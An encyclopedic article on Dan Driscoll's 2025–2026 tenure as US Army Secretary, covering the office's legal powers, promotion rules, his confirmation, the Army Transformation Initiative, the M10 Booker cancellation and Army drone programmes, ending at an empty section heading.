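# Dan Driscoll as US Army Secretary, 2025–2026: His Tenure, His Resignation and His Move to OpenAI

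## The office of Army Secretary and how Driscoll came to hold it

Daniel P. Driscoll, born in 1986, is an American investor, lawyer and former Army officer who served as the 26th US Secretary of the Army from 25 February 2025 to 2 September 2026. The Army Secretary is the civilian head of the Department of the Army, the part of the Pentagon that recruits, trains and equips American soldiers. As secretary, Driscoll cut and merged Army organisations, pushed the service towards drones and commercial technology, and took a US peace proposal to Kyiv for President Donald Trump. He resigned after months of conflict with his superior, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced on 2 November 2026 that it had hired him.

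The conflict is hard to follow without knowing some of the law behind it. An Army Secretary runs an enormous department but has almost no independence from the Secretary of Defense.

### What an Army Secretary controls

*Department of the Army* (2022), a chapter of the U.S. Code, sets out the secretary's job. The president appoints the secretary from civilian life, with the Senate's consent, and the secretary conducts "all affairs" of the department. The chapter lists twelve functions, including recruiting, organising, supplying, training and mobilising soldiers, equipping them (research and development included), and constructing and repairing equipment and buildings. The secretary also assigns soldiers and civilian staff to their duties and writes the department's regulations. In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Daniel P. Driscoll*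 (2025), Driscoll also listed the functions that belong to the secretary's office alone, among them weapons buying, auditing, the comptroller's work on finances, and dealings with Congress and the press.

Driscoll's official U.S. Army biography, *Hon. Daniel P. Driscoll*, puts the Army's workforce at nearly a million soldiers, including the National Guard and the Army Reserve, and more than 265,000 civilians. Driscoll said the budget was roughly $200 billion.

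The Army Secretary's duty is to meet the "operational requirements" of the combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run US forces in a region such as Europe or the Pacific. This means sending them units that are ready to fight. He can decide which drones a battalion trains with, for example, but he does not command it in war and has no formal say over where it fights. Orders for military operations go from the president to the Defense Secretary, and from him to the combatant commanders.

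Even inside the Army his authority has a condition attached. The department operates under the "authority, direction, and control" of the Defense Secretary, and the same phrase stands in front of the list of the Army Secretary's own functions. He answers to the Defense Secretary for carrying out decisions on policy, programmes and budget, including ones he argued against. The U.S. Code does leave him one outlet: he may take his own recommendations to Congress, provided he informs the Defense Secretary first. (Since an executive order of September 2025 Hegseth has also used the title Secretary of War. The law and the powers are the same.)

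The Army chief of staff serves under the secretary as the Army's highest-ranking officer and the secretary's senior military adviser. Gen. Randy George held the post when Driscoll arrived. The chief of staff presides over the Army Staff, and several organisations report directly to him, including the military academy at West Point. He also belongs to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. They serve at the pleasure of the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), so an Army Secretary has no power to protect the chief of staff's job.

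### How an officer becomes a general

Promotion is a place where all these people have a hand in the same decision. For a colonel in line to become a brigadier general, the lowest of the general ranks, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The Army Secretary convenes a selection board, a panel that considers candidates for the next rank. The U.S. Code requires boards for promotions up to major general, the two-star rank. According to RAND's *Promotion Boards*, the secretary sets the maximum number of promotions, supplies the names of the officers to consider and issues guidelines on the skills the Army needs.
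2. The board recommends the officers it thinks best qualified. Officials with authority over the board may not coerce its members or reprimand them for their choices.
3. The Army Secretary reviews the board's report, but only to check whether the board broke the law, regulations or its guidelines. If it did, he returns the report with a written explanation and a board revises it. Where candidates have served on the Joint Staff or hold joint qualifications, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs reviews the report too.
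4. The Army Secretary sends the report, with his recommendations, to the Defense Secretary, who passes it to the president to approve or disapprove.
5. The White House sends the approved nominations to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and the full Senate votes on them, as GAO's *Military Generals and Admirals* describes. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, is Congress's audit agency.)

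Under section 618 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, only the president can remove a name from a promotion board's list of new generals. For promotions to colonel and below, the Defense Secretary or his deputy can also remove names. The Army Secretary cannot remove names in either case, but he, like the Defense Secretary, can recommend that an officer be removed from the list of new generals. If the recommendation rests on information the board never saw, the officer has a right to see that information and respond.

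Officials can also stop a promotion more quietly. The Defense Secretary can delay a list because Section 618 sets no deadline for forwarding a report. After approval, either secretary may delay an individual officer's appointment because of an investigation, credible adverse information or doubts about fitness. Such a delay is normally limited to six months, but the Army Secretary can extend it. A single senator can also place a hold on nominations. GAO found that one senator's blanket hold in 2023 lasted ten months and affected 447 nominees.

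The annual defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 requires that Congress be notified when the president or the Defense Secretary removes a name from a promotion list for any reason other than misconduct. According to the Congressional Research Service, no law required the Pentagon to tell Congress about delayed promotions as of July 2026, but a Senate committee had proposed a bill that would, after press reports that Hegseth had delayed or blocked promotions, including those in his dispute with Driscoll.

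Three- and four-star generals are selected differently. The practice varies by administration, but Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that service chiefs and secretaries typically choose the three-star candidates, with input from the Defense Secretary and the White House.

### Soldier, lawyer, investor

Driscoll grew up in Boone, North Carolina. His grandfather was an Army decoder in the Second World War and his father an infantryman in Vietnam. His father took him to West Point when he was in elementary school, and Driscoll told UNC-Chapel Hill for *Dan Driscoll is the soldiers' CEO* (2025) that he kept the dog tags he had made there. He finished his degree at the University of North Carolina in three years and earned his commission as an armour officer through Officer Candidate School in 2007. He completed Ranger School, led a cavalry scout platoon in the 10th Mountain Division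 at Fort Drum, New York, and went with it to Baghdad in 2009.

Accounts differ on how long Driscoll served in the Army. Breaking Defense (2025) gives three years, the American Legion (2024) gives three and a half, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said four. The official biography gives a date for his commission but none for his departure. *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll is stepping down after 18 months* (Finley and Madhani, 2026) has the most exact dates. Citing the Army, it puts his service from August 2007 to March 2011, about three years and seven months, and his Iraq deployment from October 2009 to July 2010. He left as a first lieutenant. Former regular officers must wait seven years after active duty before they can become Army Secretary, and Driscoll, counting from March 2011, had waited nearly fourteen.

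Driscoll went to Yale Law School on the GI Bill, the federal programme that pays for veterans' education, and graduated in 2014. He met JD Vance, the future vice president, at Yale. He then worked at an investment bank, co-founded a "venture studio" that launched small and medium businesses in North Carolina, and became chief operating officer of a $200 million venture capital fund. He was also chief strategy officer of a healthcare business for a time.

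In 2020 he ran for Congress in North Carolina's 11th district, the seat Mark Meadows had given up. He came sixth of twelve in the Republican primary, with between 8 and 9% of the vote. Senator Markwayne Mullin, an Oklahoma Republican, later said he and Driscoll started getting to know each other after that defeat. By the end of 2024 Driscoll was a senior adviser to Vice President-elect Vance.

### Nomination, hearing and vote

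Trump announced the nomination on 4 December 2024, calling Driscoll "a disruptor and change agent". Few people in Washington had an opinion of him. *'No One Knows Who He Is'* (2025), a Military.com article from the week of his hearing, quoted an unnamed Senate staffer who called his résumé "about as thin as it gets". The article compared him with Mark Esper, an Army Secretary in Trump's first term, who had left the service as a lieutenant colonel and then worked on national security policy in Congress and the Pentagon. But the staffer thought Driscoll had an advantage over many of Trump's other nominees because he came without baggage.

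The doubt had some basis in law. Since 2016 the statute has called for the secretary to be chosen from among people "most highly qualified" by background and experience, including those with management or leadership experience, but only "to the greatest extent practicable", which leaves the judgment to the president and the Senate. Driscoll answered that he would surround himself with experts and that he had led soldiers in combat and teams in several industries, but those teams were all far smaller than the Army.

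The hearing took place on 30 January 2025, the morning after an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Nomination of Mr. Daniel P. Driscoll* (2026), shows a mostly friendly hearing. Mullin and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, introduced Driscoll. Blumenthal had heard from two of Driscoll's friends from Yale, Blumenthal's son Matt, a Marine veteran, and Jake Sullivan, who had just finished as President Joe Biden's national security adviser. Both vouched for Driscoll's intellect and willingness to follow the facts, but their endorsements did not address the question of his management experience.

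Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat and former Army helicopter pilot, pressed that question hardest. She told Driscoll he had done "very poorly" in their private meeting the week before. There he had put the size of a division at 3,500 soldiers, which is about the size of one brigade, and could not name an African country with US troops in it. At the hearing he got the brigade figure right, but he called the Army's field manual on operations its training manual and did not name the components of "force posture" when she asked for them. She also said that he had plainly done some homework since they met and that she was impressed.

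Duckworth and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan both asked Driscoll what he would do with an unlawful order. He rejected the premise that Trump would give one and said he would follow only lawful orders. He told Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the committee's senior Democrat, that the Army gave too much weight to time served when promoting people and could learn from companies that look for the best person for the job. Mark Kelly of Arizona asked in writing about a proposed "warrior board" to weed out disloyal generals. Driscoll replied that the Army should promote on merit and that he would strengthen its non-partisan tradition, but he did not say whether he opposed such a board.

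He was most at ease on technology. He said the Army could not keep firing $4 million missiles at $400 drones. He told Senator Gary Peters of Michigan that, as he understood it, the Army got new AI models only when they were released to the public, which was also when China got them. Earlier access, he said, might extend a six-month American lead to nine or twelve months. When Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts asked whether he thought the revolving door, in which senior Pentagon officials take jobs with contractors they had dealt with, was a problem, he answered, "I do, Senator."

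In his prepared statement, Driscoll promised to be a secretary of the soldiers, "not of the Generals or of the Bureaucracy". The committee sent his nomination to the full Senate on 11 February, and the Senate confirmed him on 25 February by 66 votes to 28. The Military Officers Association of America's *Senate Confirms Daniel Driscoll as New Army Secretary* reported that 16 Democrats voted for him, but also that he had never held a senior post in the Defense Department. At least some of that goodwill lasted until he resigned in 2026, when Reed said Driscoll had dealt with Congress "candidly and consistently", and Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman and former Army Ranger, called him smart and well versed in policy.

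Vance swore him in the same day. The Army biography and the caption on the official photograph both give the date as 25 February, although the UNC-Chapel Hill profile puts the ceremony in early March. At 38, he was the youngest person ever to hold the office.

Six weeks later, in April 2025, the administration also made him acting director of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, the Justice Department agency that enforces federal gun and explosives laws. He replaced FBI director Kash Patel, who had been acting director since February. An acting official fills a vacant post without Senate confirmation, so Driscoll had no second hearing. He held both posts for a year, until the Senate confirmed Robert Cekada as the bureau's director in April 2026.

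## Reorganising the Army, 2025

On 30 April 2025, nine weeks after Driscoll took office, Hegseth sent senior Pentagon leaders a memo ordering the Army to reorganise. Driscoll and Gen. Randy George, the Army chief of staff, responded the next day with a letter to the whole service, in which they named the programme the Army Transformation Initiative.

The plan was formally Hegseth's, but the Army probably had a large part in it. According to Defense One's *One year in, Army’s transformation efforts are under fire* (2026), the Army had been pursuing many of the items for months or years, and Hegseth made them his own by putting them in a memo. The timing fits that account, since Driscoll and George could hardly have worked out a detailed reply overnight, and the press had reported the first of the big mergers earlier that week.

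### The directive and the letter

In the memo, which Small Wars Journal's *Secretary of Defense* (2025) reprinted in full, Hegseth told the Army to put the defence of the US homeland and the deterrence of China first. He offered no new money. The Army had to pay for the changes "within existing resources", so cuts to old equipment and headquarters would have to finance the new weapons. Most of the new capabilities came with deadlines:

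- **2026:** drones in every division by the end of the year, along with "launched effects" (small uncrewed aircraft that soldiers release from the ground or from a larger aircraft); 3D printing in operational units; defences against drones in platoons, and in companies a year later.
- **2027:** missiles that can hit moving targets on land and at sea; AI-driven command systems at theatre, corps and division headquarters; "electromagnetic and air-littoral dominance", which roughly means control of the radio spectrum and of the low airspace where small drones fly.
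- **2028:** modernised plants that can build up wartime stocks of ammunition.

John Ferrari, a retired Army major general at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, called the plan bold in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders ‘comprehensive transformation’ of US Army, merging offices and cutting weapons*. He thought its repeated use of 2027 was no coincidence, because the year matched recent estimates of China's capacity. The plan set no dates for the cuts and mergers.

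Hegseth also wanted to change how the Army bought equipment. He asked for budgets that fund a capability, such as drones, instead of a specific product, so that the Army could switch products quickly. He asked for "right to repair" terms in contracts, because the Army often cannot fix equipment when the manufacturer holds the technical data. Congress had already shown some scepticism about flexible budgets, and it was unclear whether the Army could move money this way without congressional approval.

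In *Letter to the Force*, Driscoll and George (2025) divided the reorganisation into three lines of effort: new weapons, a leaner structure, and an end to waste and obsolete programmes. "We are trading weight for speed, and mass for decisive force," they wrote. They said they had already ordered a second round of changes.

Driscoll estimated in May 2025 that the programme could save $48 billion over five years, a little under 5% of the Army's budget of roughly $200 billion a year. Nobody outside the Army could check the figure. The Army's 2026 budget request gave expected savings for some individual weapons, but no consolidated list of costs and savings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2026).

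### The weapons cuts

At a press conference on 1 May, Driscoll said the Army kept buying equipment it did not need because of "parochial interests" and the lobbyists who "crawl around" the Pentagon and Congress. He said they had succeeded for far too long. The familiar argument is that a weapon brings income to its maker and jobs to the districts where it is built, so the maker lobbies for more orders and the members of Congress from those districts vote for the money, whether or not soldiers still want the weapon.

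Driscoll and George named four products in the letter: the AH-64D, an older model of the Apache attack helicopter; the Humvee; the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a newer and better-protected truck; and the Gray Eagle, a large surveillance drone.

The letter refers to cancelling "procurement" of the AH-64D, but the bigger change was the Army's plan to get rid of the ones it had. George said they were very expensive to maintain and that the Army's readiness rate would rise without them. Alex Miller, George's chief technology officer, could not yet say whether newer AH-64E models would replace them.

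General Atomics, which makes the Gray Eagle, objected to the word "obsolete". Its spokesman, C. Mark Brinkley, said that the company had kept modernising the drone despite low funding and "an unclear vision from the US Army", and that the Army would still need to do reconnaissance without getting soldiers killed. Brinkley was defending his employer's product, but his second point is fair, and it came up again when the Army reorganised its helicopter units.

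These were mostly statements of intent. In July 2025 an Army spokeswoman said that only one programme, the M10 Booker light tank, was officially being cancelled. Neither the memo nor the letter mentions the Booker by name.

### The M10 Booker

Driscoll announced the end of the M10 at the same press conference, calling it "a classic example of sunk cost fallacy", the habit of continuing something because of money already spent on it.

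The Army wanted such a vehicle because its infantry brigades had nothing armoured with a large gun that could move with the soldiers and destroy a bunker or a machine-gun position. In 2013 leaders of the 82nd Airborne Division, a parachute force, asked for a light tank like the retired 16-ton Sheridan that they could drop from a C-130 or C-17 transport plane.

In Defense One's *The Army made a tank it doesn’t need and can’t use* (2025), Miller explained what went wrong. The team writing the requirements soon found that nothing with roughly the Sheridan's size and capability would fit in a C-130, but they carried on. In 2015 the Army's requirements council decided that the vehicle did not have to fit in a C-130 or be airdroppable, which made it much less useful to paratroopers. Nobody wanted to make later edits because any change would have restarted the approval process. The design had to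 work with a radio system that the Army first fielded in 1990. The Army also felt locked into buying 504 vehicles, because a 10% rise in programme cost would have triggered a new review.

The M10 weighed 42 tons. In 2024 planners at Fort Campbell in Kentucky, one of the bases due to receive it, realised that eight of the post's 11 bridges would crack under it. Then the Air Force changed its loading rules, and a C-17 could carry only one M10 instead of the two the Army had planned for.

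In 2018 the Army gave General Dynamics Land Systems and BAE Systems contracts worth up to $376 million each to build prototypes of what became the M-10 Booker. General Dynamics won and in June 2022 received a $1.14 billion contract for up to 96 vehicles at about $12.8 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's M-10 Booker* (2025). Using budget documents, Army Times (2025) put research and development at between $349 million and $460 million and production spending at $1 billion or more. The Army originally planned to spend over $4 billion on the whole programme.

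The Army had 26 of the vehicles on 1 May 2025, 18 of them with the 82nd Airborne for testing. Other counts differ. Budget documents show 84 ordered by the end of fiscal 2024, while the Army told the Congressional Research Service that it had 38 under contract, and Defense One reported in July that only three were in service. The figure of 26 delivered is the most reliable, since the Army gave it to both the research service and Defense News.

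Driscoll cancelled the M10 Booker at about the last moment when doing so could save much. *M10 Booker*, by the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), records that the Army finished its operational and live-fire tests by April 2025. A decision on full-rate production was due by June. "It ended up medium," Driscoll told Defense News in an interview that Army Times carried. He said that the Army, as the customer, had helped create "this Frankenstein" and in the past "would have just made it work".

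On 11 June the Army issued a "termination for convenience", which lets the government end a contract even when the supplier has done nothing wrong, but usually requires it to pay the supplier's costs. The Army said in *Army to cease procurement of M10 Booker Combat Vehicles* (2025) that it would ask to move the remaining 2025 funds to other weapons, and that it expected significant further savings within 18 to 24 months, though it gave no figure. In July its spokespeople said that the Army was still negotiating the termination fees and that the net savings would not be known "for some time", according to Defense One's *After axing the M-10 tank, the Army's not sure what happens next* (2025).

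As a very rough estimate, if the plan was $4 billion and the Army had spent about $1.5 billion on development and production, cancelling avoided about $2.5 billion of future spending, minus the fees. Whether that is a saving depends on what the Army buys for the infantry instead. *The Modernization Dilemma* (Blakesleay, Brittingham and Heath, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis by three Army acquisition officers, found that the Army had no replacement or validated alternative and still needed a vehicle of this kind. Miller had hoped that a new, lighter version of the Abrams, the Army's main tank, might fill the role.

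Driscoll's reasoning about sunk costs still holds. The first $1.5 billion was gone whatever he decided, and the vehicle no longer suited the troops or the kind of war it was meant for. Carlton Haelig, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told The Washington Times (2025) that battlefields had become much more hostile to armour, especially vehicles without a main battle tank's protection. Blakesleay and his co-authors similarly concluded that the M10 and two earlier cancelled programmes all failed because they could not meet the changing demands of combat.

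The finished vehicles went to a depot in Anniston, Alabama. Two Marine officers publicly asked for them, and a retired Army general suggested offering any left over to Taiwan.

The M10 is a poor example of the lobbying problem, though. General Dynamics had spread the work over Michigan, Ohio, Alabama, Florida and Pennsylvania, which is supposed to protect a programme, but House appropriators still backed the cancellation. Miller and Driscoll both described a failure inside the Army, and George's remedy was also internal. He began approving new requirements for only 120 days, after which the developers had to show that they could build the product at an acceptable price. Other cuts fit Driscoll's theory better. The same appropriators restored money for several programmes that the Army wanted to end, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Back Army’s M-10 Booker Cancellation, Rebuke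 Other Proposed Cuts*.

### Merging the headquarters

The Army moved faster on its own headquarters, where it needed less from Congress. On 1 October 2025 it merged Army Futures Command, which worked out what weapons and units the service would need, with Training and Doctrine Command, which ran its schools and wrote its manuals. Driscoll and George wanted the people who design future units under the same roof as those who recruit and train soldiers for them. The new Transformation and Training Command has its headquarters in Austin, Texas, and three parts:

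- Futures and Concepts Command, for experiments and the design of future forces
- Combined Arms Command, for schools, training and doctrine
- Recruiting Command

The first of these was renamed U.S. Army Futures and Autonomous Systems in October 2026, after Driscoll had left (Sampson, 2026, *LaNeve to industry*).

The second merger combined Forces Command, the Army's largest command and its main provider of combat units, with Army North and Army South, which cover the Americas. The Army activated the resulting Western Hemisphere Command at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, on 5 December 2025 (Sampson, 2025, *Army stands up Western Hemisphere Command in major force restructure*). On the same day, it reassigned I Corps to its Pacific command, III Corps to its command for Europe and Africa, and XVIII Airborne Corps to the new command. The Army planned for the new command to be fully operational by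 summer 2026. Hegseth had also ordered a third merger, of the Army's munitions and sustainment commands.

Driscoll and George promised to eliminate 1,000 staff positions at the Army's headquarters, without saying whether these were civilian or military. They also promised fewer generals but gave no number. Breaking Defense had reported that the Army was considering a plan to make the chief of staff and his deputy the only four-star generals in its internal posts. If it was, it did not carry out the plan, because a four-star general heads each of the two merged commands.

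### Smaller brigades and fewer helicopter squadrons

The changes to combat units affected more soldiers. By early 2026 the Army had carried out a good part of them, going by the information that its staff gave the Congressional Research Service:

| Change | Plan | Carried out by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry brigades become "mobile" brigades | All 14 active and 20 National Guard brigades | Eight converted in October 2025, two of them National Guard |
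| Air cavalry squadrons close | One in each active combat aviation brigade | Seven closed between October and December 2025 |
| Medical evacuation helicopter units shrink or change | No number in the letter | Seven restructured in December 2025 |
| Security force assistance brigades close | Four of six | Two closed in October 2025, two more due to close |

An infantry brigade has about 4,500 soldiers and a mobile brigade about 1,900. The Army argues that a smaller unit with light vehicles and more drones can move faster and is harder to hit. It had been testing the idea in a few brigades before Driscoll arrived. But it is not obvious that a brigade less than half the size can do all the same work.

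Security force assistance brigades train foreign armies. The Army reportedly wanted the brigades' experienced soldiers back in ordinary units, though Driscoll and George did not mention the brigades in the letter. The brigades mainly serve the combatant commanders, whose needs an Army Secretary must by law meet. The Congressional Research Service could not establish whether those commanders had any say in the initiative.

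The helicopter changes drew the sharpest criticism. Air cavalry squadrons use Apache helicopters to scout ahead of a division. R.D. Hooker, writing in Defense One in May 2025, said that closing the squadrons would remove half of each division's 48 attack helicopters, "a massive reduction in combat power". The Army answered that drones would take over the scouting and that the Apaches would move to other formations to be used for attack. This keeps the helicopters in the Army but does not fully address Hooker's concern, which was about what each division has available.

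The drones were also uncertain. In February 2024, under the previous administration, the Army ended work on a new scout helicopter after spending about $2.6 billion, and planned to rely partly on a new reconnaissance drone instead. In June 2025 it ended the competition for that drone too, according to GAO's *Future Vertical Lift*. Within the same period of about 16 months, it also declared the Gray Eagle obsolete and decided to take the Apaches out of the cavalry. Army leaders told GAO that the need for deep reconnaissance remained, but that commercial companies were developing drones faster than the traditional defence industry and that buying from them would give the Army more choice. They may well be right, but the squadrons closed before anyone could know whether this approach would work.

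Army officials also told GAO that none of the new aviation decisions were final because they depended on the outcome of the 2026 budget. By the time GAO published its report in March 2026, the Army had cut seven squadrons.

### "We need to see your homework"

Most of the early criticism in Congress was about the lack of analysis behind the plan. On 4 June 2025 Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told Driscoll and George that he liked the plan's broad structure. "But we need to see your homework," he said. More than a month after the announcement, he was still waiting for an assessment of what the Army required, a detailed blueprint and a timeline.

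Driscoll told the committee that the plan had been made "with the soldier in mind" and spoke of the troops he had met in the Middle East, in Europe and on the southern border, according to *Soldiers Driving Army Transformation Efforts*, from the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), a private group that supports the service. This did little to answer Rogers, who had asked for documents.

The House Appropriations Committee was blunter, writing in its report of 16 June that it was "disconcerted by the manner" in which the Army had presented its plans. It had not received complete budget details or an account of the risks of giving up each weapon, so it could not fully consider the initiative in its spending bill. It demanded a briefing by the end of July and 30 days' notice of any further changes. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a separate report on the helicopter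 units by 15 February 2026, including a description of the technology that would replace the air cavalry's scouts.

Much of this was still missing a year later. The Army requested $252.8 billion for 2027 and used a new name for the programme, "Continuous Transformation", but the public documents did not show how much of the money was for it. The request would also add 18,300 soldiers, mostly in fields such as air defence, artillery and cyber. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask how this growth fitted with the cuts elsewhere. It also warned that some people might see "transformation for the sake of transformation" if the Army set no measures of success.

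By then Hegseth was having doubts of his own. At a hearing in mid-May 2026 Rosa DeLauro, a Connecticut Democrat, asked him about the Army's plan to buy far fewer helicopters. Sikorsky builds the Black Hawk in her district, so this was close to the behaviour Driscoll had complained of. But she and her colleagues also argued that if production lines and their suppliers shut down, the Army could not simply start buying again a year or two later. Hegseth replied that there were "some very good things" in the initiative and some that needed another look, but would not say which. Speaking about an Air Force radar plane, he also said that the Pentagon had shed its "divest-to-invest mindset", although a year earlier he had ordered the Army to sell off old equipment to pay for new.

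Defending the helicopter cuts, an unnamed US official told Defense One that the Army had enough helicopters for a war and that leaders who had to "tighten their belts" preferred to spend the money on munitions, drones and cyber capabilities. The official also said that the Army had sent many experts to brief Congress and had not heard from Hegseth's office about any changes to the plan.

Driscoll appeared before the House Armed Services Committee on 15 May with Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff following George's ousting. Rogers asked again for a concrete plan. John Garamendi, a California Democrat, complained of "enormous inconsistency in direction" and asked for the top three or five parts of the initiative. When members raised Hegseth's remarks, Driscoll said he did not know "all the depth of what was implied", but that the Army would take a hard look with Hegseth's office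 and make sure its plans matched Hegseth's.

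## Drones, commercial software and AI, 2025–2026

Driscoll wanted cheap drones and commercial technology to do much of the work of the equipment the Army gave up in 2025. Trump called him the "drone guy", as Clerkin (2026) noted in *What Ukraine's 'Amazon-for-war' website can teach the US*. Driscoll changed the Army's buying rules considerably. His effect on what soldiers carry is harder to establish, because many of his best-known numbers were targets, and some programmes associated with him belonged to Hegseth or began under earlier leaders.

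### Lessons from Ukraine

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones that cost roughly $800 each. Four days later Driscoll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Army had to talk more with the companies whose drones were being used in current wars (Schere, 2025, *Driscoll says Army must talk with manufacturers of drones*). By October he was citing the attack to make an argument about price, telling Fox News and other reporters that Ukraine had taken out "almost $10 billion worth of Russian equipment with $100,000 worth of drones".

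The $100,000 is about right for the aircraft alone (117 times $800 is $93,600), but it excludes the cost of smuggling them deep into Russia. Schere put the damage at $7 billion, and even a tenth of that would have been a very good return. But a surprise raid on parked bombers is little help in working out how many drones an American brigade needs. Gen. James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, asked in October whether a brigade needed 80, 100, 200 or 300, and admitted that the Army probably did not know. He wanted soldiers to find out by using drones.

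Driscoll hoped that "every infantryman will have a drone with them". In a speech that month he called drones "the perfect convergence of artificial intelligence" with better batteries, materials and sensors, and said they were "reshaping how humans inflict violence on each other", as DefenseScoop reported.

Driscoll worried at least as much about enemy drones. In September 2025, days after Dutch and Polish fighter jets responded to Russian drones over Poland, he told reporters that defending against drones was "problem 1A" for the country, according to Fox News. George said the Army wanted an interceptor costing $2,000 to $4,000 to use against a $5,000 drone.

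In November 2025 the Army's European command told a battalion to learn from dedicated drone forces such as Ukraine's. The Army decided to end the experiment the following August, as Military Times reported in *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe* (2026).

### SkyFoundry and the million drones

SkyFoundry was the Army's plan to build small drones in its own depots and arsenals, plants that mostly repair equipment and make ammunition. Four Republican senators introduced a bill for it in July 2025, about three months before the Army set out the details. They wanted a government-run factory at the Red River Army Depot in Texas that could eventually make a million drones a year.

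The Army's version spread the work over several sites. Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois would make the frames, Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania the motors and electronics, and Red River the propellers. Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky would design prototypes using comments from soldiers.

SkyFoundry was only one of several drone plans running at once, and the press often mixed up their targets:

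| Goal | Who set it | Where the drones would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap drones in every squad by the end of 2026 | Hegseth, July 2025 | US industry, working with the services |
| 10,000 a month within about a year | Mingus and other Army officials, October 2025 | Army depots, through SkyFoundry |
| At least a million in two to three years | Driscoll, November 2025 | Depots and private companies |
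| More than 300,000 over two years | The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme | Private companies |

Driscoll gave his figure in a Reuters interview that The Independent carried. The Army was then acquiring about 50,000 drones a year, and he called the increase "a big lift". He thought the Army might acquire half a million to several million a year after that. Clerkin put Russia's yearly drone output at 4 million and China's at 8 million.

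Driscoll's goal of a million drones always depended on private companies. At 10,000 a month, the depots would make 360,000 drones in three years, a little over a third of what he wanted. An Army spokesperson told Fletcher (2025, *Army aims to produce 1 million drones in next 2-3 years*) that the Army meant to "produce and procure" the drones and was not trying to outdo industry.

Mingus said the Army would reach its depots' target of 10,000 drones a month "by this time next year, if not more", according to DefenseScoop's *Army aims to manufacture 10,000 drones per month by 2026*. But another official said the year would start only when the money arrived, and that the drones were for training, as Defense Daily reported in *Army Wants SkyFoundry To Manufacture 10,000 Drones Monthly Within A Year*.

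The best public guide to what "cheap" meant is Drone Dominance, a separate Pentagon programme that Driscoll did not run. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a plan to spend $1 billion on one-way attack drones in four rounds. In the first, from February to July 2026, twelve companies would supply 30,000 drones at $5,000 each. In the last, five companies would supply 150,000 at $2,300 each. At that final price, a million drones would cost $2.3 billion, roughly 1% of one year's Army budget, so money was probably not the main obstacle. The difficulty was that hardly anyone in the United States could make drones in such numbers. The senator who opened a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2026 described both the Pentagon and the American commercial industry as "years behind the curve".

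### What the depots delivered

Tobyhanna shipped its first drones on 28 August 2025, before the Army had announced the monthly target, according to *Tobyhanna Army Depot's first drone shipment takes flight* (Weinschenk, 2025). These were first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies using a live video feed. Their frames were 3D-printed at Rock Island. The depot did not publish the size of the shipment.

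By March 2026, SkyFoundry, the Army's plan to build its own cheap drones, had changed. Rich Martin, who manages supply chains at Army Materiel Command, said that the idea of the Army alone producing the drones the nation needed "was probably a bad narrative". He told Defense Daily, in *Army's SkyFoundry Plan To Build Own Cheap Drones Has 'Evolved'*, that SkyFoundry was "100 percent a commercial partnership". He said neither the Army nor the country could make drones on that scale.

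While Congress was considering the SkyFoundry bill, Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, had argued in *Commercial Innovation, Not Government Production, Will Win Drone War* that a government-owned factory could undercut the dynamism the industry needed. Martin came fairly close to her view on who should make the drones, but he saw a use for the depots. He said that companies large and small innovate at a pace the Army cannot always match, but that they then need a way to produce their designs in quantity, and the Army has production capacity.

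The Army's later steps fit that description. On 30 June 2026 Tobyhanna opened an assembly line that can make about 500,000 drone motors a year (Weinschenk, 2026, *New Army capability advances DOW drone initiatives*). At four motors each, that would be enough for about 125,000 ordinary four-rotor drones a year, close to the old target of 10,000 a month, but these figures reflect capacity rather than actual output. In August the depot signed an agreement with Darkhive, a company whose staff can lease space there and use the production lines (Grant, 2026, *Tobyhanna Army Depot enters first-of-its-kind arrangement for rapid sUAS component production*).

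The motors seem good. Two of them powered a small drone for eight hours and 41 minutes in July 2026, a world record for its kind. The Army was still testing the motors that August, and several units were training with depot-assembled drones, according to the U.S. Army's *Motors assembled at Tobyhanna Army Depot power drone to world-record flight*. By late summer 2026 SkyFoundry was supplying parts and drones for training, but it was not yet the mass producer that officials had promised the previous October.

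The Army did much better when it bought something that already existed. The clearest case of the fast buying Driscoll had been promising came during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026, when the Army ordered 13,000 Merops interceptors, small drones that destroy other drones. At a press briefing in May 2026 covered by Fox News, Driscoll said the Army began the purchase on the fifth day of the operation and had a contract by the tenth, for a product it had never bought before. He said interceptors were reaching the region "in the thousands" by day 20. This is his own account, and he did not say how well the interceptors worked.

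At the same briefing he announced "an Amazon for war", an online marketplace where about 25 allied countries could order drones and defences against them. Ukrainian units already had a similar one. The American version would at first sell only US products, and in May officials still described it as a future project. The Army was also about to start a competition for low-cost interceptors, in which companies would have roughly 120 days to demonstrate their systems.

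### Buying commercial first

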